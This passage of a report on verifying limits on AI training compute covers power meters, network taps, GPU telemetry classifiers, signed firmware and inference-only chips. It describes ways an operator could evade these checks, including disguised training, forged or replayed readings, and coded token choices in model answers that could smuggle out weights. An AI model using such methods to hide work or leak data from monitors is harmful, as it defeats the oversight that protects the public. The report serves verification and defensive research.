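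Batteries could make a training run's power draw look flat by storing energy while the chips exchange data and releasing it while they compute. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in each cycle, but training would not slow down. Honest operators may install similar equipment because swings in power draw can disturb the grid, so a verifier can't treat a flat load as evidence of cheating. It can place a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would charge and discharge in step with training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs meters there too.

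The tracker is also designed only for synchronized training with a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Most runs fall in that range in Ko and Zhu's model, but Mughees and colleagues also describe exchanges 20 to 40 times a second, which would need a much faster meter. If the chips don't wait for each other, the rhythm may be weak or absent. In one simulated example, the three classifiers detected between 47 and 100 percent of recordings.

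The run's size relative to the site also matters. The tracker still detected every run when the largest one used only 20 percent of the site's variable power, but smaller training runs used the rest. A cheating operator would more likely run inference alongside its training, and the test doesn't show how well the tracker would do then.

All these site-level results come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real cluster with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. Measurements on one chip can't replace that test, because a single A100 has no other chips to wait for, and its power varied by only about 0.4 percent over each training step.

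### Timing without size

A training rhythm at the example site would show that an operator who claimed to do only inference was probably lying, but it would not show that the operator had broken the agreement. A run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs no declaration, produces the same kind of rhythm as one of 10^26, so the verifier also needs to know the run's size.

Power readings help the verifier estimate L, the time in the formula C = N × L × H × U. Suppose the tracker finds a training rhythm at the example site for two days and no sign of training during the rest of the month. In two days at peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.4 × 10^25 in 8-bit. Both are below the 5 × 10^25 that Baker and colleagues' buffer would allow. The verifier could clear the site if it had reason to believe the tracker hadn't missed a disguised run on the other days.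 If the rhythm lasted for 29 days, the run could have exceeded the limit, but it could also have been a much smaller run on some of the chips.

Total energy use alone can't rule out hidden computation, because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide if the verifier knew only the total energy and the declared work. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format and also on the values in the calculation. Even when the verifier knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range was 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules. The verifier has to allow for the top of that range, so an operator whose declared work uses less can spend the difference on hidden work.

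The bound on hidden work is a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format, so it can exceed 100 percent if the hidden work uses a faster format. The table applies these shares to the example site over 29 days, during which its chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed. The table is only an illustration, since the measurements came from A100s and nobody has repeated them on a whole site.

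| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it can't rule out | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and number format, amount hidden in a real test | At least 41% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Energy and number format, theoretical upper limit | 116% | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% | 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Also that hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads they measured | 7.1% | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
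| Also that the chips stayed warm throughout | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The real test compared pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden computation. At the scale of the example site, the hidden computation would be about as large as the whole threshold. The most favourable row would leave too little room for a violation, but it depends on assumptions about what the operator is hiding. It also requires the verifier to know the chips' clock speed, and no method for checking that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work lowers the upper limit only to about 100 percent.

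Rerunning the declared work also requires the operator's model and data, so the last three rows of the table need a sealed device as well as a power meter.

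## What network traffic shows

A large training run has to move huge amounts of data between chips, while inference moves much less data between groups of chips. A verifier could therefore test a claim that a site's chips did only inference by measuring the site's traffic, without reading the data. Batteries can smooth out a site's power draw, but they can't hide the traffic from training.

### What moves between the chips

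The chips that share one copy of a large model pass intermediate results to each other. A large training run uses many such groups of chips, each processing its own share of the batch. At the end of every step, the groups have to combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how much to adjust each weight.

Each weight has one gradient. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per gradient, the gradients for a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes (TB), and every group has to send at least that much in every step. If a step takes two seconds, each group sends at least 1 TB per second.

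During inference, the chips that share a copy of the model still exchange intermediate results. The software may also move the KV cache, a store of partial results for the text so far, from servers that read prompts to servers that write answers. But separate copies of the model don't need to combine results, so this traffic can stay within a few dozen servers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used groups of 4 servers to read prompts and groups of 18 to write answers. Only users' requests and the answers have to enter or leave this set of servers.

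A million tokens of English text take about 4 megabytes (MB). Services usually send far more because they stream each token to the user in its own message, along with an ID, the model's name and other details. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates about 250 bytes per token. A service that returns a million tokens a second would therefore send about 250 MB per second, 1/4,000 of what one group sends in the training example.

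Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, also worked out the traffic for a unit of 32 servers with 256 H100s, a common building block of AI data centers. At the speeds DeepSeek has published, one unit would generate about 385,000 tokens per second and send out 0.77 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that inference naturally has a property called compartmentalization, which training of the most advanced models necessarily lacks. It proposes protocols to check a data center for this property while the operator keeps its secrets and continues to run inference.

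### How a network tap works

The simplest tap is a passive splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two optical fibres. It sends 5 or 10 percent of the light to a monitor and lets the rest continue. The monitor turns the light into bits and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, for each batch of data. It sends only the signed hashes to the verifier, who records when they arrived. The operator keeps the original data.

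Nobody can recover the data from its hash, but any change to the data would change the hash, so the operator can't substitute different data when the verifier later asks to check a particular hash. The operator also needs to know that the tap sends only hashes. A second splitter on the tap's output gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, and the operator can recalculate each hash from its own records.

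If a message held only one token in a predictable format, the verifier could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 or so possibilities and comparing the results. To prevent this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or covering about 100 network packets with each hash, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026).

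The cost depends on where the tap sits. The table gives Cankaya's estimates, which come from component prices.

| Position | What passes through | Method | Cost as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that leave the building | Requests, answers, files, remote logins | Hash everything | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Training data, weights being loaded or saved | Hash everything | 0.3–0.5% |
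| Fibre links between chips | Gradients, intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Intermediate results | None ready for use | No estimate |

Taps at the edge of the building are cheap because a few fibres carry everything that enters or leaves. Cankaya estimates that the parts for a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, even allowing for 100 times as much traffic as text answers alone would produce. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost about $9.3 billion.

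### Why the verifier has to sample

The links inside the building carry too much data to record. If one 256-chip unit uses half its top-level switches to connect to other units, those links can carry about 200,000 Gbit/s in both directions combined, or more than 2 million TB a day at full speed. If only some links were recorded, hidden work could use the others.

Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen splitter at a time to the monitor, so the operator can't predict which transfer the verifier will see. Recording 0.01 percent of the traffic would produce about 20 Gbit/s, which one inexpensive processor could probably handle. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's price.

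The higher estimates in the table are for links deeper inside a unit. Many of these use a type of fibre that carries too little light for a splitter, so the operator would have to replace the equipment at both ends. Copper links can't be split at all, so a verifier would need the chip or switch manufacturers to add a monitoring port, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year. The problem is growing, since Nvidia already joins 72 chips by copper in one rack. Google's pods connect more than 9,000 of its own chips, enough to train a leading model without sending traffic through a tap between pods.

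### What the volume of traffic shows by itself

Suppose the verifier learns only how many bytes crossed each link and when. The example site has 100,000 H100s, grouped into about 390 units. If all the H100s were generating text for users, about 300 Gbit/s would leave the building.

Training needs very little outside traffic. The 17 trillion tokens that a trillion-weight model can train on within the limit are roughly 70 TB of text, which averages only 0.2 Gbit/s over the 29-day run. An operator who trained all month while claiming to serve users would therefore have suspiciously little traffic. The operator could hide this by sending filler requests and answers through the network edge, which a byte count couldn't distinguish from real ones.

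Traffic between units is harder to fake because an operator can add bytes but can't remove the ones that lockstep training needs. If little data moved between units all month, the verifier has good evidence that the units didn't train one large model in lockstep. This holds even if the operator encrypts its traffic, because encryption doesn't hide the volume.

Heavy traffic between units is weaker evidence of training because other activities can cause it too. Copying a 1 TB model to every unit at the example site would move about 390 TB, and scientific simulations can also keep many servers in constant contact. Regular bursts across all units would be stronger evidence, and the verifier could compare their timing with the rises and falls in metered power.

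Byte counts also give a rough estimate of the model's size, which is P in the formula 6 × P × D, because the size determines how many gradients each group sends. Counting the bursts gives the number of training steps, but not D, because the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed in each step. The operator may also object that its model's size is a secret.

### Checking a record means running the model

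To learn what the chips were doing, the verifier has to test the hashes. It picks one at random, and the operator supplies the original data, such as a user's question and the model's answer. A computer checks that the data match the hash, then runs the declared model on the question to see whether it gives the same answer.

This last step needs the exact weights, so they have to enter a sealed device. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, Cankaya places the device inside the operator's data center so that no secrets leave the building. The device contains at least three small clusters built from independently sourced parts, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters all do the same calculation, and the device releases a result only if they agree. If they find no problem, the device can output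 just the list of hashes they checked.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed device. These are cryptographic proofs that a calculation was done correctly, and they would let the operator keep the weights on its own machines. They are still very slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Without the proof, that pass would take the chip about a second or less.

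The verifier needs only as many random checks as it does for a chip list, about 3,000 if 0.1 percent of the records are false.

A matching answer shows that the declared model could have produced it, but not how much computing the operator did. Baker and colleagues point out that this matters if the verifier wants to add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for all the chips' time. An operator could overstate how often it ran a job, or declare a model whose answers a smaller model can predict. It could also submit code containing calculations that don't affect the result and then skip them, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest trick to deal with. Any of these would free chip time for a secret training run.

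A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because it could come from a hardware fault or a software error. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate them.

The operator also has to keep all the data it might be asked for. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would send out at most 1.26 million TB of answers a year, and that hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the site. Much of this data would be users' private conversations, which Baker and colleagues list as a confidentiality problem.

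### Limiting what answers can hide

The Oxford design is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building. All traffic passes through a gateway that hashes the content. To prevent hidden messages, the gateway also overwrites the unused or arbitrary parts of each packet's header with random numbers, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

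A model's answers can carry hidden information. Language models usually pick each token at random from several likely ones, so a cheating operator could pick tokens that spell out a code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a way for an attacker to steal weights. The paper notes that Anthropic has limited how much data its servers can upload, but can't easily restrict the answers, which amount to about 1 TB of tokens a day. The proposed defence gives the verifier the seed, the number that determines the random choices, so the verifier can re-run the model and see which token it should have picked.

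Re-running a model doesn't reproduce every token, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the software arranges the work. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, each token could still hide less than 0.5 percent of the roughly 17 bits it could otherwise carry, or about 0.1 bits. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips could therefore still leak about 40 megabits per second if the operator controlled every answer, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

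*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another ICML 2026 paper, focuses on measuring this leftover information. The verifier picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A token that the calculation gave probability p contains −log₂ p bits of unexplained information, which is 1 bit at 50 percent, about 0.1 bits at 93 percent, and 0 bits at 100 percent. Better predictions therefore leave less room in the outputs for results of undeclared work.

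Exact re-running would remove most of the remaining room. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also from ICML 2026, reports that common inference software gives repeatable results if the operator records the right information. According to Cankaya's overview, that information is the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment.

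Even then, an operator could leak information by pretending that a chip had failed partway through an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at the normal rate of hardware failures, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 1,000 bits a day this way. Leaking a 1 TB model at that rate would take millions of years.

Limits on network traffic restrict the export of results, but they don't prevent secret work inside the building. An operator could train a model past the 10^26 FLOP limit and keep it there. It couldn't serve that model to users under another model's name, because the answers wouldn't match when the named model was re-run. It could still ask the secret model a question and smuggle out a very short answer.

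### Wiping the chips' memory

MIRI's design includes an optional check on what the machines are storing. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A server secretly storing a model wouldn't have room for all the random data. It could fetch the missing pieces from another machine, but that takes one or two microseconds, about ten times as long as reading from its own memory, so the verifier can look for slow replies.

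For a limit on training, such a wipe would mainly help by interrupting a long secret run. The operator would lose the partly trained model unless they moved it elsewhere before the wipe, through links that the verifier can tap. The verifier would need to wipe all connected machines at once, or the operator could move the model to one that was still running.

Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its built-in disks several hours. If a full wipe took three hours and happened once a week (invented figures), the operator would lose 1.8 percent of its chip time.

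### What exists and what is only a design

Nobody has tested a complete system of this kind at an AI data center. Some of the parts are commercial products, and others have only been proposed.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on fibre links | Commercial products; the German stock exchange has used 60 devices in Frankfurt | A trial at an AI data center |
| Devices that clean packet headers | A prototype built on a network switch at Rice University | A version that rival states could both accept |
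| The Oxford gateway | A design, and a simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second | Hardware about 8,000 times faster for the example site |
| Exact re-running | A proof of concept on a model with 4 billion weights | Efficient software for the largest models |
| Memory wipes | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | A demonstration that reply times can tell one server's memory from another's |
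| Sealed device with three parties' computers | A design | A prototype |

Tapping traffic at the network edge and re-running the computation looks closest to practical use for inference. Cankaya proposes starting with a small inference-only trial, which he thinks engineers could build from off-the-shelf components. Training is harder to check this way because the verifier would have to sample the internal links or treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit.

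### Slowing the links instead of watching them

A verifier could also limit the links between units to speeds high enough for inference but too low for large-scale training. Cankaya and colleagues mention earlier proposals to enforce such limits with networking equipment outside the chips. The operator could then do anything within each unit, and the verifier would only have to check that no faster links existed.

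A single unit of 256 H100s could perform at most 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than a tenth of the threshold in the running example. At least 13 units would have to work together to exceed it in a year. Links of 10 Gbit/s would be far too slow for the units to train in lockstep, because one exchange of 2 TB of gradients would take 27 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second at full speed.

Developers can get around this by having each unit train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the units exchange and average the changes to the weights. They can also shrink each number to 8 bits, which cuts the exchange for a trillion-weight model to about 1 TB. The last column of the table assumes an exchange every 500 steps, two seconds per step, and chips that sit idle during the exchange.

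| Limit per unit | Compared with the unit's text traffic | Time for one lockstep exchange | Time left for computing with an exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.3 times | 4.4 hours | 11% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 times | 27 minutes | 56% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 130 times | 2.7 minutes | 93% |

A limit of 100 Gbit/s would hardly affect the newer method. A limit of 1 Gbit/s would affect it, but would leave almost no spare capacity for permitted inference. Loading a new 1 TB model into a unit would take more than two hours, compared with about a minute and a half at 100 Gbit/s. Image and video services would need more bandwidth than text services, and a model too large for one unit would run very slowly. An operator who could keep the chips computing during the exchange would lose less time than the table shows.

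The limit would also block legal training runs below 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier could impose it only on chips that the operator had set aside for inference. It would do little on hardware like Google's, where one pod is large enough for a major run. It would be less useful under the MIRI draft treaty, because a single unit of H100s could reach that treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in about 46 days at peak speed.

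### Training at distant sites

The same methods let distant data centers train one model together. Two sites that exchanged 1 TB every 500 steps would each send an average of 8 Gbit/s, less than 3 percent of the traffic leaving the example site when it serves users at full capacity. Even with an exchange every 100 steps, the average would be 40 Gbit/s. A verifier who only counted bytes at the edge could easily mistake this for ordinary traffic. Lockstep traffic would continue inside each site, so internal taps and power meters could still detect the training.

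In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, an influential version of the method. With eight copies of a small model, it matched the results of lockstep training while sending 500 times less data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers across three continents. By the 6 × P × D formula, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

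Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training text. Its developers called it the largest collaborative run of this kind. The formula gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 1/200 of the threshold in the running example.

Training across distant sites can be only modestly slower. Prime Intellect reported that INTELLECT-1's chips spent 83 percent of their time computing when the servers were on several continents, and 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. At those rates, the 29-day run at the example site would take 35 days across continents or 30 days within the United States. Copies of the model also drift apart when they train separately for longer, so the model may learn less from each operation. It is unknown whether that loss stays small for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

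A company with its own fast links doesn't need these methods. Google trained Gemini Ultra in lockstep across several data centers in 2023, and Epoch AI has estimated that the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Lockstep training between sites produces so much traffic that a tap at either end would probably detect it.

For slower exchanges, the verifier would have to rely on the hashed record. If it asked about an outgoing batch, the operator would have to explain a large block of numbers that no declared model could have produced as an answer. This would work even if the other site were hidden, as long as every link out of the first site's building had a tap.

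## What the chips themselves record

Nvidia's data-center chips report their own power draw, temperature and activity so operators can spot faults and idle machines. A verifier could use the same readings to test a claim that the chips did only inference. The readings cover each chip separately, even inside racks where the verifier can't tap the copper links, and they require no extra meters. But they reach the verifier through computers the operator controls.

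### Nine readings

Programs get these readings through the Nvidia Management Library, which works with every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. The table lists the nine readings that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses, sampled once a second, to tell training from other work.

| Reading | What it measures | What it suggests about the work |
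|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of recent time in which the chip was running any program | Whether the chip was busy or idle |
| Memory utilization | Share of recent time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory | High when memory speed holds the work back, as in generating text |
| Memory used | Gigabytes occupied | Rough size of the model; training also has to store gradients and intermediate results |
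| Power draw | Watts | How hard the chip is calculating; regular dips suggest training steps |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | How long a heavy load has lasted, since heat follows power with a delay |
| Processor clock speed | Cycles per second of the calculating units | Drops when the chip reaches its power or heat limit |
| Memory clock speed | Cycles per second of the memory | Mainly separates idle chips from busy ones |
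| Data sent to the rest of the server | Megabytes per second | Saving copies of a model, returning results |
| Data received from the rest of the server | Megabytes per second | Loading a model, training data or users' prompts |

Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari cite a debugging program, Nsight Compute, that measures much more but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine readings don't include traffic over the fast links between chips, which another Nvidia tool can report.

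A verifier can't use "GPU utilization" as the U in the formula C = N × L × H × U, because the reading could be 100 percent whenever the chip is always running something, however little of its capacity it uses. Yuan and Long (2026) write in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that a GPU's arithmetic units run at a single-digit percentage of their capacity while the chip generates text. Using a reading of 100 percent would therefore overestimate the computation by a factor of more than ten.

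No single reading identifies training. By the 6 × P × D formula, training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to be the hardest sign of training to disguise. But a chip can work just as hard on other tasks. In their tests of 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Reading long prompts matched training almost exactly. Their classifier therefore relies mostly on how the readings change over time.

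### What the readings leave out

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations in a second, and the nine readings for that second take up about 36 bytes. Each reading is a total or an average for the whole chip. Two models of the same shape with different weights would produce nearly the same readings, and none contains any text, code or weights. Rahman and Tajdari call the readings "content-agnostic" for this reason, though they did not test what a determined rival could work out from them.

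From memory use, a rival could work out the largest model a chip could be holding. The readings would also show when a large job started and stopped and how busy the company's chips are. They would still reveal far less than the high-speed probe on the H200's power cables.

At 36 bytes a second, one chip's readings take up about 1.1 GB a year. Readings from all 100,000 chips at the example site would take up about 114 TB a year, so a verifier could keep them all.

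### Twenty kinds of disguise

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, totaling about 117 hours. They count 162 different workloads, although the table in their paper adds up to 149. The runs included ordinary training, training disguised as something else, inference, and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

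The researchers then trained a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It classifies each 30 seconds of a chip's readings as training or not. On runs not used to train it, it was right 98.2 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent, which is high for a fleet of thousands of chips. With only 5 seconds of readings, accuracy was just over 98 percent.

The site-level power tracker needed at least two readings per second to follow the training rhythm. The classifier needs only one per second, probably because it has nine signals from each chip and doesn't depend on a single rhythm.

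In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on new disguises designed to exploit its weaknesses, then retrained it on them. The rounds produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well it would detect an unforeseen disguise, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work of a type missing from the training data | 97.6% classified correctly |
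| Disguised training of a family the classifier had learned | 100% detected |
| Disguised training of an unfamiliar family, average of 18 families | 95.2% detected |
| The four of those families that used several chips at once | 99.6–100% detected |
| Two unfamiliar families designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier | 87% and 43% detected |

The classifier detected five of the 20 families less than 90 percent of the time, at rates of 87, 87, 80, 59 and 43 percent. The family it detected least often hid fine-tuning, which involves much less computation than a large training run. The good results with several chips are more relevant to the running example, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips.

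Both families in the last row assume that the operator has seen how the classifier works. They escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time against the version the operator had studied. A verifier would therefore have to guard its classifier as carefully as operators guard their weights, or expect to retrain it often.

The 100 percent in the second row is a strong reason to store old readings. If researchers discovered a new disguise in October, the verifier could retrain the classifier and rerun it on the readings from March. To avoid detection, an operator would need its disguise to stay undiscovered for as long as the agreement lasted.

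The tests used no machine larger than a single server with eight chips and trained no model with more than 70 billion weights. The disguises used only standard AI software, not custom code written for the chip. The data also included no inference service with many simultaneous users, which is probably what most operators would say their chips were running. Until someone records such a service at full scale, nobody can say how often the classifier would mistake it for training.

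### Chips the classifier had not seen

Verifiers won't have sample data for every chip on the market, so Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each of nine GPU models after training it on the other eight. It was 100 percent accurate on eight of the models. For the B200, a recent data-center chip, they report 99.4 percent accuracy in one part of the paper and 99.8 percent in another.

These figures are higher than the 98.2 percent for the whole data set, probably because this test left out disguised training. The classifier had also seen many of the same workloads on other chips, so the test shows that it can handle new hardware, but not whether it can do so when the workloads are also new.

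Training on data from a single GPU model was less useful. A classifier trained on one data-center chip was more than 90 percent accurate on other data-center chips, but one trained on a consumer graphics card was often less than 50 percent accurate on them. A verifier would need readings from several data-center GPU models.

All nine models came from Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own monitoring software, and the verifier would have to repeat the work on them before checking a site like Horinger.

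### Falsified readings

Each reading passes from the chip to Nvidia's driver, then to the server's operating system, then to the monitoring program and finally to the verifier. The server's operator can change the numbers anywhere along that path, and could invent them or record a day of real inference and replay it every day while the chips train. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers, so it has the same weakness.

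Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator can't do this. This is reasonable when the operator is a customer renting chips, because the cloud company controls the server and can take the readings itself. A cloud company could use the method today to notice a customer who trains while claiming to do something else. The method would also help against a customer who splits one run among several providers, if each provider could recognise its part as training. A state checking a company in a rival state can't rely on the same assumption.

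The verifier could compare the chips' reported power with readings from a meter outside the operator's control. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer with a smart plug, across 49 workloads. During ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer.

The comparison also exposed four families of disguise that made the computer's main processor work much harder. Under these disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, which the chip's own readings don't include, compared with 68 to 80 watts during honest AI and scientific work.

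If each rack had a power meter, an operator falsifying the chips' readings would have to make them add up to the rack's true total. This rules out crude forgeries, such as reporting that a busy chip is idle, but not replaying a recording of real inference that used about as much power as the secret training.

### Making the readings trustworthy

To close these gaps, the verifier needs hardware that the operator can't secretly alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a monitoring processor beside each AI chip and an enclosure that protects both. The table compares this design with two cheaper steps, signed readings and secure firmware (code that runs inside the chip).

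| Measure | What it would prevent | In chips on sale now? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed readings | Inventing, changing or replaying readings on the way to the verifier | Partly; chips can sign statements about their identity and software | Probably a firmware update |
| Secure firmware | Replacing the code that takes the readings | Yes, in chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer | New firmware from the manufacturer |
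| Tamper-evident enclosure | Opening the server unnoticed to alter the hardware | No | A retrofit, or a new chip generation for protection built into the chip |
| Separate monitoring processor | Having to trust the chip's own report | No | A retrofit, or a new chip generation for a processor built into the chip |

Signed readings are the closest to being ready for use. Aarne explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that processors, GPUs and network chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. With Confidential Computing, a GPU can also prove which program it is running. A chip could sign its power and memory readings in the same way. If the verifier included a new random number in each request, as in the location test, the operator couldn't reuse old readings.

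A signature shows which chip sent the reading, but not whether the code behind it reported accurately. Secure firmware addresses this. Many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and some also block downgrades to older versions. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software changes the fastest to deploy, but these changes rely on the chips' existing security, which doesn't stop every physical attack.

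Firmware could also deal with an operator who stops reporting. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop the chip from working unless its licence was renewed periodically. An auditor could withhold the renewal until it had received the readings.

Rival states would disagree over who signs the firmware. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for Nvidia's chips, and China has little reason to trust an American company to write code that reports on Chinese data centers. The United States would have the same concern about Huawei. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the monitoring system to be open source, and to accept updates only when enough preselected parties approve them.

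The enclosure protects against physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne say that for verification it only has to show when someone has tampered with it, because the aim is to ensure that nobody can open many devices without inspectors noticing. If the parties also wanted to guarantee how the chips would be used in future, the enclosure would have to disable the chip as well.

Inspectors could check a random sample of enclosures, as they would check serial numbers. But technicians have to open servers to repair them. At the invented 5 percent failure rate used earlier, repairs would break 5,000 seals a year at the example site, and an inspector or a trusted technician would have to witness each repair or reseal the server afterwards.

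A monitoring processor would help the verifier most, because the verifier would no longer have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the processor were built into the AI chip, it would be very hard to bypass, and nobody could divert chips from the factory before it was added. A retrofitted processor could go into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card. It would be quicker to install but easier to disconnect, which is one reason for the enclosure.

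The monitoring processor's location determines what it can measure. A processor that only measures power would reveal no more than the other methods in this section. In the design Petrie and Aarne prefer, the processor sits between the AI chip and the network, so all the data the chips exchange would pass through it. It could count FLOP across many chips, but the operator would have to trust a sealed device.

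### How long new hardware takes

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a monitoring processor to all leading chip designs might take one to four years. After a new generation goes on sale, the old one remains useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. If they started in December 2026, it would be complete between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

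That estimate is too short for the running example. An H100 may be too slow to help build the best models in 2031, but about 3,200 of them running at peak speed could still perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Under a fixed limit, the verifier would need the old chips to be retrofitted, scrapped or watched in some other way.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that research has to start before governments need the results, because hardware changes take a long time to reach the market. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centers that companies plan to build before 2030.

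They guess that AI companies would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with support at the highest level. For the example site, which would cost about $4.5 billion, 1 to 2 percent is $45 million to $90 million.

### Inference-only chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed replacing today's AI chips with inference-only chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. A verifier would then check which chips are installed instead of what they are doing, so it wouldn't depend on readings that an operator could falsify.

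Three members of the group, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarise the plan in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop production of chips that can train AI but still allow inference-only chips. Operators would phase out their older chips as the inference-only ones became available. The three think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves" under international control, for openly declared research.

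The plan relies on a concentrated supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. A few governments could therefore control which chips the world produces. Inspectors would have to check each approved design and then monitor the plants, which is much less work than monitoring every chip in use.

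Fithian also argued in an interview with Nautilus that any violation that mattered would be too large to hide. He said training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. That argument is weaker for a fixed limit, because in the running example 100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in 29 days, and a cheating operator could use fewer chips for longer.

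Chip companies already have a commercial reason to make specialised inference chips. Yuan and Long argue that today's GPUs have far more arithmetic capacity than generating text requires, and that buyers have to pay for it to get the memory they need. A chip with more memory and less arithmetic capacity would be better for inference but slower for training. If each chip had a tenth of the H100's arithmetic speed, an operator would need about 32,000 of them to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, instead of 3,200 H100s. OpenAI has developed an inference chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

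### Whether a chip can be made unable to train

Chips designed for inference can sometimes be used for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Amazon's Inferentia, which one developer used for training in 2023. They think operators could probably repurpose some current inference chips without much effort, so future ones would have to be made deliberately inefficient at training. They expect this to take one to four years and warn that developers would work hard to get around the restrictions. Some chips may already be unsuitable for training because they can perform operations only in a fixed order.

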